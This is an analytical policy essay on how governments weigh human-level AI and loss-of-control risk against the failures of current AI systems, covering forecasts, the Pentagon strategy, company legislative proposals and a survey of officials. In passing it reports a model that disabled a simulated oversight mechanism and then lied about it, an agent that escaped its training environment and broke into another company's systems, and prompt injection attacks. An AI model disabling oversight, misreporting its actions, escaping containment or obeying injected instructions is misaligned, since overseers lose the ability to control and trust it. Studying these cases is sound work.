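# How seriously policymakers take human-level AI, compared with the failures of present AI systems

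## The two worries and how governments came to them

Governments have two worries about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that systems already in use make mistakes, treat some people worse than others, or break down when conditions change. The other is that systems may soon match or exceed people at most intellectual work and escape human control. Policymakers (legislators, ministers, senior officials and their policy advisers) divide their limited time and money between the two worries, usually without saying so. Researchers have rarely measured both worries on the same scale.

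### Human-level AI and loss of control

Human-level AI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. The more common name is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and forecasters' definitions of it vary enough to shift predicted dates by years. Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Laws tend to use plainer categories. General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and statutes often define it by the computing power used to train it.

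The main fear about such systems is loss of control, in which AI acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, discusses this at length. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) argues that a severe loss of control would happen only if AI had the capability to undermine oversight, were inclined to use it, and were deployed somewhere that gave it the opportunity. AI might undermine oversight by hiding what it does or surviving attempts to shut it down, and an energy grid or a cloud computing platform might give it the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger first. A risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's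 prospects is usually called an existential risk, but a loss of control could be less severe than that.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause such an outcome. Their evidence stops before December 2025, however, and part of it quickly became outdated. They reported that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with little or no human oversight, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours and six minutes. The figure appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Completing three-hour tasks is still far from a loss of control, but the ability to operate independently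 for sustained periods was one of the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues had found missing.

### How present systems fail

An AI system is reliable if it does its job correctly and consistently enough for people to depend on it. The failures that Bengio and colleagues list include legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and a chatbot that offered bereaved passengers a reduced fare that did not exist. The chatbot was on Air Canada's website and wrongly told a customer that the discount was available after travel. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation. The stakes are higher in medicine, where one study found that models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of questions. Many kinds of failure have become less common, but as of the 2026 edition no combination of methods made systems reliable enough for critical domains.

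A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those it was built for, or when someone attacks it. Some image classifiers, for example, mislabel pictures when the background lighting changes. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent reads them while working for its user and follows them. Defence is difficult because neither the developer nor the user controls the hostile text.

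Fairness is whether a system treats people and groups without unjustified differences. One of the best-known failures of fairness occurred at the Dutch tax administration, which screened childcare benefit claims with software that flagged risky applications, partly based on whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. Officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined some of them, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only partly responsible, since harsh rules and human caseworkers caused much of the harm.

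General-purpose models show a milder form of unfairness when they perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. Bengio and colleagues mention this but otherwise say little about fairness. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, but the 2026 edition left it out to concentrate on risks at the frontier. It was meant to complement broader assessments, such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The 2026 edition therefore gives good evidence on both reliability and loss of control, but much less on fairness.

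### Where the worries meet and where they part

Bengio and colleagues place reliability and loss of control under one heading, malfunctions, but keep the two distinct. They describe an experiment that shows how the two can overlap. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is a robustness failure because the system stopped doing its job when its surroundings changed. It is also a small case of misalignment, the tendency of an AI system to act against human intentions, because the agent had learned to reach a place when its makers wanted it to fetch a coin. The mistake is harmless in a game, but it could be expensive in an agent that runs servers or moves money, and a more capable agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

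AI agents increase the overlap between the two worries. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts on its own, so people have fewer chances to step in. Both worries also depend on testing, which has become less reliable. Models have become better at finding loopholes in evaluations and at distinguishing a test from real use, so a good score is weaker evidence both that a system is dependable and that it lacks dangerous capabilities. In one laboratory study, a model instructed to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In a system that keeps a company's accounts, the same behavior would be considered a reliability failure.

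The two worries differ most clearly in their evidence. An official who wants to act on faulty benefit screening can read audits, complaints and court judgments. The evidence on loss of control is mostly laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical analysis. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Present failures raise the dilemma as well, but a government can usually see the harm its delay has done and change course, which it might not be able to do after a loss of control.

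Present failures also have identifiable victims, which probably gives them an advantage in ordinary politics that has little to do with the relative size of the risks. The Dutch parents had lawyers and eventually a parliamentary inquiry. Loss of control would threaten everyone, but so far it has no victims who can go to a legislator. Heads of government and security agencies may give it more attention than present failures, because they are unlikely to devote a summit to cases as small as an airline refund.

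The two worries also tend to produce different laws. A rule against discrimination in benefit screening governs a use of AI, regardless of who built the software. Rules against loss of control usually govern the model and the company that trains it, because waiting until someone puts the model to a particular use could be too late. The two approaches overlap, however, because the danger from an agent depends partly on how it is used, including what it can access and what it has permission to do. A rule that kept poorly tested agents away from power grids would address both worries.

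### Official attention from the 2010s to 2026

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founding figures of computing, raised the possibility of losing control of machines decades before governments had policies on AI. The policy work of the 2010s was mostly about systems in use. Brundage and Bryson wrote *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) while the White House was holding public workshops on AI, after the European and British parliaments had also explored the subject. They asked who should be liable when driverless cars go wrong, and how agencies could protect people from biased or unsafe systems in health, finance and employment. They also discussed autonomous weapons and the disruption of jobs. They did not ask about human-level AI, but they did warn that intelligent systems could behave in dangerous ways nobody had foreseen.

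Brundage and Bryson had to argue that AI needed a policy at all. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, had told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation." In October 2016, the White House largely set aside the longer-term worry in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It expected general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. Later documents dealt with nearer-term problems. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles that called for fairness and robustness, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems mainly by the risks of their uses.

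OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public warnings about AI followed in 2023. In March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China signed, covered both worries. It stressed the particular risks of frontier AI, including misuse and problems of control, and also recognised fairness, accountability, privacy and human rights.

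By early 2025 governments were talking more about growth, competition with China and national security. President Trump revoked an order of President Biden's that covered both the testing of powerful models and discrimination by algorithms. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes that year. The change probably drew attention away from fairness more than from catastrophic risk, because officials could still study some catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as security problems. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, showed the same shift in his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. He wrote about trust, adoption, security and growth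 but never mentioned loss of control, to which the scientists devote a section of the report.

Alarm returned in 2026. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, testified to a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management.

### Forecasts in late 2026

How much attention human-level AI deserves depends partly on when it will arrive, and several prominent forecasts moved closer in the autumn of 2026. Kokotajlo's group has one of the shortest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts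 at virtually all tasks, which is closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain number, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said there might be modelling errors, but thought them very unlikely to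 change the main conclusions. Simple extrapolations of several other trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Hassabis, who once thought regulation premature, now expects AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years. His standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could derive general relativity. In 2023, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, was already giving about even odds of AGI by 2028.

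Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo traced their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving AI research with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, each improvement speeding up the next, until the field made about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance of this in the next three years above 50%. Erdil finds the evidence too thin for high confidence and puts it at 10–20%, which is still substantial. By Patel's account, they agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

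The panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a much later date. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a median year of 2050. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

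The survey predates the autumn's revisions, and its panel's forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert expected METR's 80% measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the Mythos preview came close to that before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that underestimation was widespread. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to give the shorter forecasts more weight than the forecasters' commercial interests might suggest, although a good record over 18 months does not establish when human-level AI will arrive.

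## What would count as taking human-level AI seriously

A minister can accept the shorter forecasts for human-level AI and change nothing, while another who thinks it is decades away can still insist that outsiders test today's strongest models. Calling either of them "serious" explains little, so it helps to look at what policymakers have done and what they gave up to do it. Five tests, ordered roughly from least to most demanding, apply both to human-level AI and to the failures of present systems.

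| Test | Human-level AI | Present failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a belief | Giving a date or probability for a defined level of capability | Naming the systems that fail, how often, and whom they harm |
| Planning in official documents | Giving an office the job of preparing for loss of control, with deadlines | Listing the systems an agency uses and what it will do when one fails |
| Building independent capacity to test | Employing people who can examine frontier models before release | Employing auditors who can examine benefit or policing software |
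| Imposing binding duties | Making developers assess and limit dangerous capabilities, with penalties | Making developers and users correct errors and unjustified differences, with penalties |
| Accepting a real cost | Delaying a model or giving up a lead over a rival | Withdrawing a faulty system that saves money |

A policymaker who states a belief about human-level AI has considered the question, and one who gives a dated forecast risks embarrassment. A vague forecast avoids that risk. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes an interview in which the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's AI adviser, went through several definitions of AGI, starting with a system that does basically anything a person can do behind a computer, but better, and ending with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio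 objects that the last definition could cover a calculator. An official who announces that AGI is coming without choosing among such definitions has predicted very little. An official who demands "trustworthy AI" but cannot name a system that falls short is being similarly vague.

A plan is better evidence, because an agency has spent staff time on it and agreed on the wording. But a strategy can list a risk without making anyone responsible for it or saying what would trigger action. Principles on fairness can be just as empty. One check is whether the plan would be any different if the agency did not believe in the risk.

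Testing costs money and can produce results a government doesn't want. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, stressed the need for AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies" in an interview for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A government can merely appear to take testing seriously by opening an institute that sees only what companies choose to show it, or whose results nobody has to act on. An agency buying ordinary software can do the same by accepting the vendor's own accuracy figures.

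Binding duties show that a government is willing to face opposition, unless no company meets the threshold, the law only requires what companies already do, or there are no penalties. A weak national law can even reduce protection if it overrides stronger state laws. A common weakness in rules for systems already in use is the requirement that a human approve each decision, which achieves little if the human approves everything.

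A real sacrifice is the hardest sign of seriousness to fake, though a government can call a delay a sacrifice when it would have happened anyway, or make a rival bear the loss. Timing also matters. The Dutch cabinet suffered serious consequences for the childcare benefits scandal, but only after officials had ruined families. Withdrawing the software while it still appeared to be saving money would have been a better sign.

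The order is only approximate, since a symbolic law can cost less than a well-staffed testing institute. The tests are also harder to pass for human-level AI than for present failures. A regulator who wants to ban discrimination can draw on decades of case law, but there is no agreed way to show that a model will stay under control. A government may therefore pass more tests for present failures without taking them more seriously.

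### Belief and caution

The tests measure two attitudes. Belief is an expectation about how capable AI will become and how soon, and caution is a willingness to give something up to avoid harm. Statements and plans are mainly evidence of belief, while binding duties and delay are mainly evidence of caution. Testing AI models can be evidence of either, because an army may test a model only to find out how useful it is.

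Expecting human-level AI soon does not necessarily make a government cautious. A government that expects AGI in 2028 may spend billions trying to build it first, a real cost that would not improve safety.

Caution is also common among researchers who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers for a report published in March 2025, and most of them had this doubt. Yet 77%, by Salvaggio's account, preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

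### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, combines strong belief in AI with little caution. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued it as a memorandum on 9 January 2026.

The document partly meets the criterion of belief. Hegseth expected AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade and saw military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. But he gave no date for human-level AI, and the terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the unclassified text.

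Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. This is a detailed plan for using more powerful AI, but the unclassified text contains no plan for losing control of it.

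The strategy mostly fails to meet the criterion of independent testing. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He ordered the department to measure how fast it deploys AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but did not require a count of errors. He also asked for benchmarks of "objectivity", mainly to exclude models with what he considered ideological tuning, though these might catch some unreliable answers.

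The duties on developers are real, but they loosen restrictions on AI use. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use", which stops suppliers from adding their own restrictions. Hegseth was also willing to accept danger to avoid delay, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

The Pentagon put speed ahead of worries about both the mistakes of current systems and any future loss of control, within the limits that statutes still impose. In a memorandum about deploying models within a month of their release, "imperfect alignment" presumably covers both kinds of problem. Hegseth treated robustness as something that improves "every day" without help from the department, and said that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place there.

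Whether this policy is "serious" depends on which danger a person fears most. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department historically made too little use of AI. Someone who fears that slow adoption could lose a war will consider few AI policies more serious than this one. Someone who fears loss of control will see a department that named the danger and then made its safeguards easier to waive. They could agree on every fact in the memorandum and still disagree about its seriousness, because the first is judging the department's belief in AI and the second its caution. Hegseth published no estimate of either risk, so outsiders cannot check how he ranked them.

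### What advocates ask for

The demands have grown. In autumn 2024 an opinion piece in TIME urged Washington to "start taking AGI seriously", mainly by making sure it could see what companies were doing with their most powerful systems and by requiring security against theft. It described these measures as light-touch and sensible even if AGI were impossible.

Two years later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much more. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He followed this in November with an outline for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton gives the details:

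- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or the training itself, subject to a defined administrative process.
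- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could add to, and he paired the outline with strong controls on chip exports to China. He rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

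An outline like this would meet the criteria of independent testing, binding duties and real cost, at least on paper. It mostly leaves out present failures. A company might have to report a serious incident caused by an unreliable model, but the five principles would not have helped the Dutch parents.

Anthropic has also accepted some delays to its own work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to improve security and alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on later ones. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.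 This difference fits his view that no company can slow down much alone, and it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary measures.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, instead proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Without those details, the proposal is closer to a statement of belief than to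 a binding duty. OpenAI can point to one sacrifice, since it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

The proposal also needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower scores are better. The score is convenient because anyone with access to a model can calculate it on an agreed text. But it is an indirect guide to danger, because new tools or further training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text.

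Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as the other two companies, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself. In a September interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks had suggested that fears of AI were overblown and "becoming a panic".

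The charge is plausible. Large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can, and a rule that slows everyone tends to keep the leader ahead. In September, Karpf (2026), a critic with very different politics, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubted that the industry should police itself.

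However, a company's motive does not determine whether its proposal is good. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his outline would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. A company seeking only protection from competitors would take a considerable risk by asking for that. Much would depend on undecided details, such as which developers the rules covered and who chose the evaluators. A high threshold would spare small competitors most of the burden.

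### The case against building policy on AGI

Some critics think that AGI is the wrong subject for policy. Salvaggio helped write a 2025 paper against treating it as the main goal of AI research, and later applied the argument to governments. The argument begins with definitions of AGI, which vary so much that officials who promise to prepare for it could be preparing for very different things. Amodei has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft prefers to define it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, adds that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

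Salvaggio thinks the vagueness also damages the science. If nobody has specified the goal, a company can present almost any improvement as a step towards it. A bridge that bears weight proves that the engineering works but not that bridges understand gravity. Similarly, fluent writing does not show that a model is on the way to general intelligence.

His other objections concern politics more than technology. People disagree about what is fair, and a goal that sounds technical hides the choice of whose values a system will serve. Funding and readily available data can steer research whether or not it meets a social need. Governments may put off hard decisions hoping AGI will make them unnecessary, for example by accepting rising energy use now because AGI might solve climate change later. Labour unions have had little say in a project that most of its supporters expect to transform work.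 Salvaggio wants policymakers to set narrower goals and include the people affected.

The AI Now Institute focuses more on who benefits from claims about AGI. It argues that the promise of imminent AGI attracts investment in computing power, which the largest companies already control, and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about present systems. It thinks warnings of extinction can help the same companies by making flawed products look all-powerful and encouraging a race with China. It points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars seeking broad advances in AI, partly out of anxiety about Japan, and which failed to meet its own goals. Like Sacks, the institute suspects that alarm serves the companies, but unlike him, it wants governments to do more about them.

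The sceptics' main evidence on timing is the AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The AI Now Institute also cites a figure of 84% who considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI. This was strong evidence against assuming in early 2025 that more computing power would be enough. But these answers are about methods, and a researcher could think that AGI needed a new idea and still expect someone to have it within five years. Salvaggio's title, about researchers who do not believe AGI is imminent, therefore goes further than the figures he quotes.

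### Would a powerful AI seek power?

A separate criticism is that very capable AI, even if it arrives, may not take control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about the period to 2070. Carlsmith argues that powerful AI agents will become affordable and there will be strong incentives to build them. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. In his argument, some misaligned agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

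Much of this depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue it. Thorstad objects that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him reach many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

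Some of the evidence for this comes from training that went wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but thinks that none shows misalignment close to the scale the argument depends on. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. That is weaker evidence, because a model may act differently as an agent than its answers in conversation suggest.

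Thorstad's most technical target is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in the current state, V\* is the highest total value the agent can obtain from that state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Power is the average ability to get whatever the agent might later want. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards. An agent that has been shut down has no options, so most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

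Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem would then imply that most agents prefer Dreamland, so either the danger has an easy solution or counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would prefer if those values were assigned to different states. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down.

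These objections show that leading arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, which is all that Thorstad claims. They do not show that the danger is small, and a government does not need proof of a danger to prepare for it. They also matter less for limited losses of control, since an agent can do serious damage without trying to take over the world. The objections are a good reason not to make enormous sacrifices because of these arguments alone, but they do not weaken the case for independent testing, which could show how real models behave.

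### What progress since 2025 has settled

The AAAI figures are now poor evidence that human-level AI is far away. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years earlier but now produce most of the leading AI companies' software. Todd compared forecasts with results and found that AI experts had underestimated recent progress. The 76% may still prove right in a narrow sense, if AGI arrives through methods that go beyond scaling up what existed in 2025, but that would not help a government that had waited because of the figure.

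Progress has also weakened the complaint that claims about AGI rest on narrow tests. The AI Now Institute objected in 2025 that benchmarks such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam consisted of closed questions with clear answers. METR's measures are closer to real work. It tests AI on software tasks that take a person several hours, and it has estimated how much AI is speeding up AI research. The escape at OpenAI also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, even though that agent was nowhere near disempowering anyone.

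Building more capable models does not settle what AGI means or whose values it should serve, and the commercial interest has grown. Amodei published his legislative outline less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

The difficulty of defining human-level AI weakens statements of belief the most. Legislators can largely avoid it by writing duties that address specific dangers, as Amodei's outline does with biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Altman and Brockman cannot avoid it as easily, because a limit on how far AI may exceed people requires an agreed way to compare the two.

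## Surveys of officials

Confidential surveys are the simplest way to learn whether officials expect human-level AI. Officials may be franker in a confidential answer than in a speech because the answer has no consequences for them. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how seriously they take the prospect. Survey answers show what officials who chose to take part were willing to write down, which may differ from what they do in office.

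When the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, announced a project to survey national security officials about AGI, its web page *AI Risk Barometer* said that researchers had rarely done so. The resulting survey gives unusually detailed evidence of what policymakers believe about loss of control, and also covers some present failures. Surveys of legislators, their staff and local officials have mostly dealt with existing uses of AI or with regulation in general.

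### Who answered the national security survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 American practitioners and experts surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Only 17%, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress, so the survey provides little evidence about legislators.

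The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered $150 for completing more than 70 questions, which it expected to take 30 to 50 minutes, and 16 people answered in an interview. This is a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The overrepresentation could be large, since 85% of the respondents work on the risks or opportunities of AI as part of their job, and officials who think AI is a passing fashion had little reason to finish the questionnaire.

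The respondents' answers also suggest that their views are unusual among officials. When the institute asked what the national security community most misunderstands about AI, they most often answered that it underestimates the pace of change. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". They would have less reason to say this if most officials shared their expectations. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, call the results a verdict "this community has already reached", but the answers fit better with the respondents being a well-informed minority.

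The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded the project and was a partner in it. It also hosts an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A funder with such a clear position can influence which questions researchers ask, even if it does not influence the answers. However, the Institute for Security and Technology states that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and two of the four work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not reprint the questionnaire, so readers have to infer the wording of most questions from the summaries.

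In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili points out that the survey opened right after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared and closed right before an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The respondents therefore had recent evidence of greater AI capability but had not yet seen the summer's incidents.

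### When they expect human-level AI

The institute defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems as those that would significantly surpass humans in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they thought each type had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI-like systems was 2032. 63% expected them by that year, and 80% by 2035. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives 2040 as the median year by which respondents were 90% confident such systems would exist. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow quickly, with a median date of 2038, although 20 of them said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen.

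These dates are much earlier than the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel at almost the same time, though that panel used a stricter definition. They are later than the autumn forecasts from Hassabis and Kokotajlo's group. Most forecasters have recently underestimated progress, so a best guess of 2032 does not look alarmist.

The median is also a rough number. "All domains" could include plumbing or mean only office work, and the definition includes no test for human-level intelligence. Seventeen respondents, about one in seven of a group that mostly works on AI, gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% date later than their 50% date. The researchers kept only their middle estimates. Some may have misread the question, but the errors are still a reason to take the median as a sign that officials expect AGI within about a decade, and to read little into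 the exact year.

Several respondents rejected the question. One did not think AGI and superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy". Others suspected that companies adjust the definitions to attract investment, which is close to the AI Now Institute's complaint. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would appear before AGI, with 39% confident, 5% very confident and 39% sceptical.

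### The chances of losing control

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. Respondents agreed more widely that the risk is worth considering, since 87% put it at 10% or higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology misreports this result in its press release and its web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, which both give 33% as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median probability, so about half of the respondents gave that figure or a higher one. The median does not show how many thought a loss of control more likely than not, but the range shows that about a quarter put the chance at 75% or more.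 At the launch event, as Mauro records, Tkeshelashvili went further and described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, which a median of 33% does not support.

The definition of the event is also unclear. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report omits that phrase. An agent that escapes its test environment for a weekend would fit the report's description but not the press release's. Respondents who had the broader description in mind may have been forecasting something like the incidents that became public days after the survey closed.

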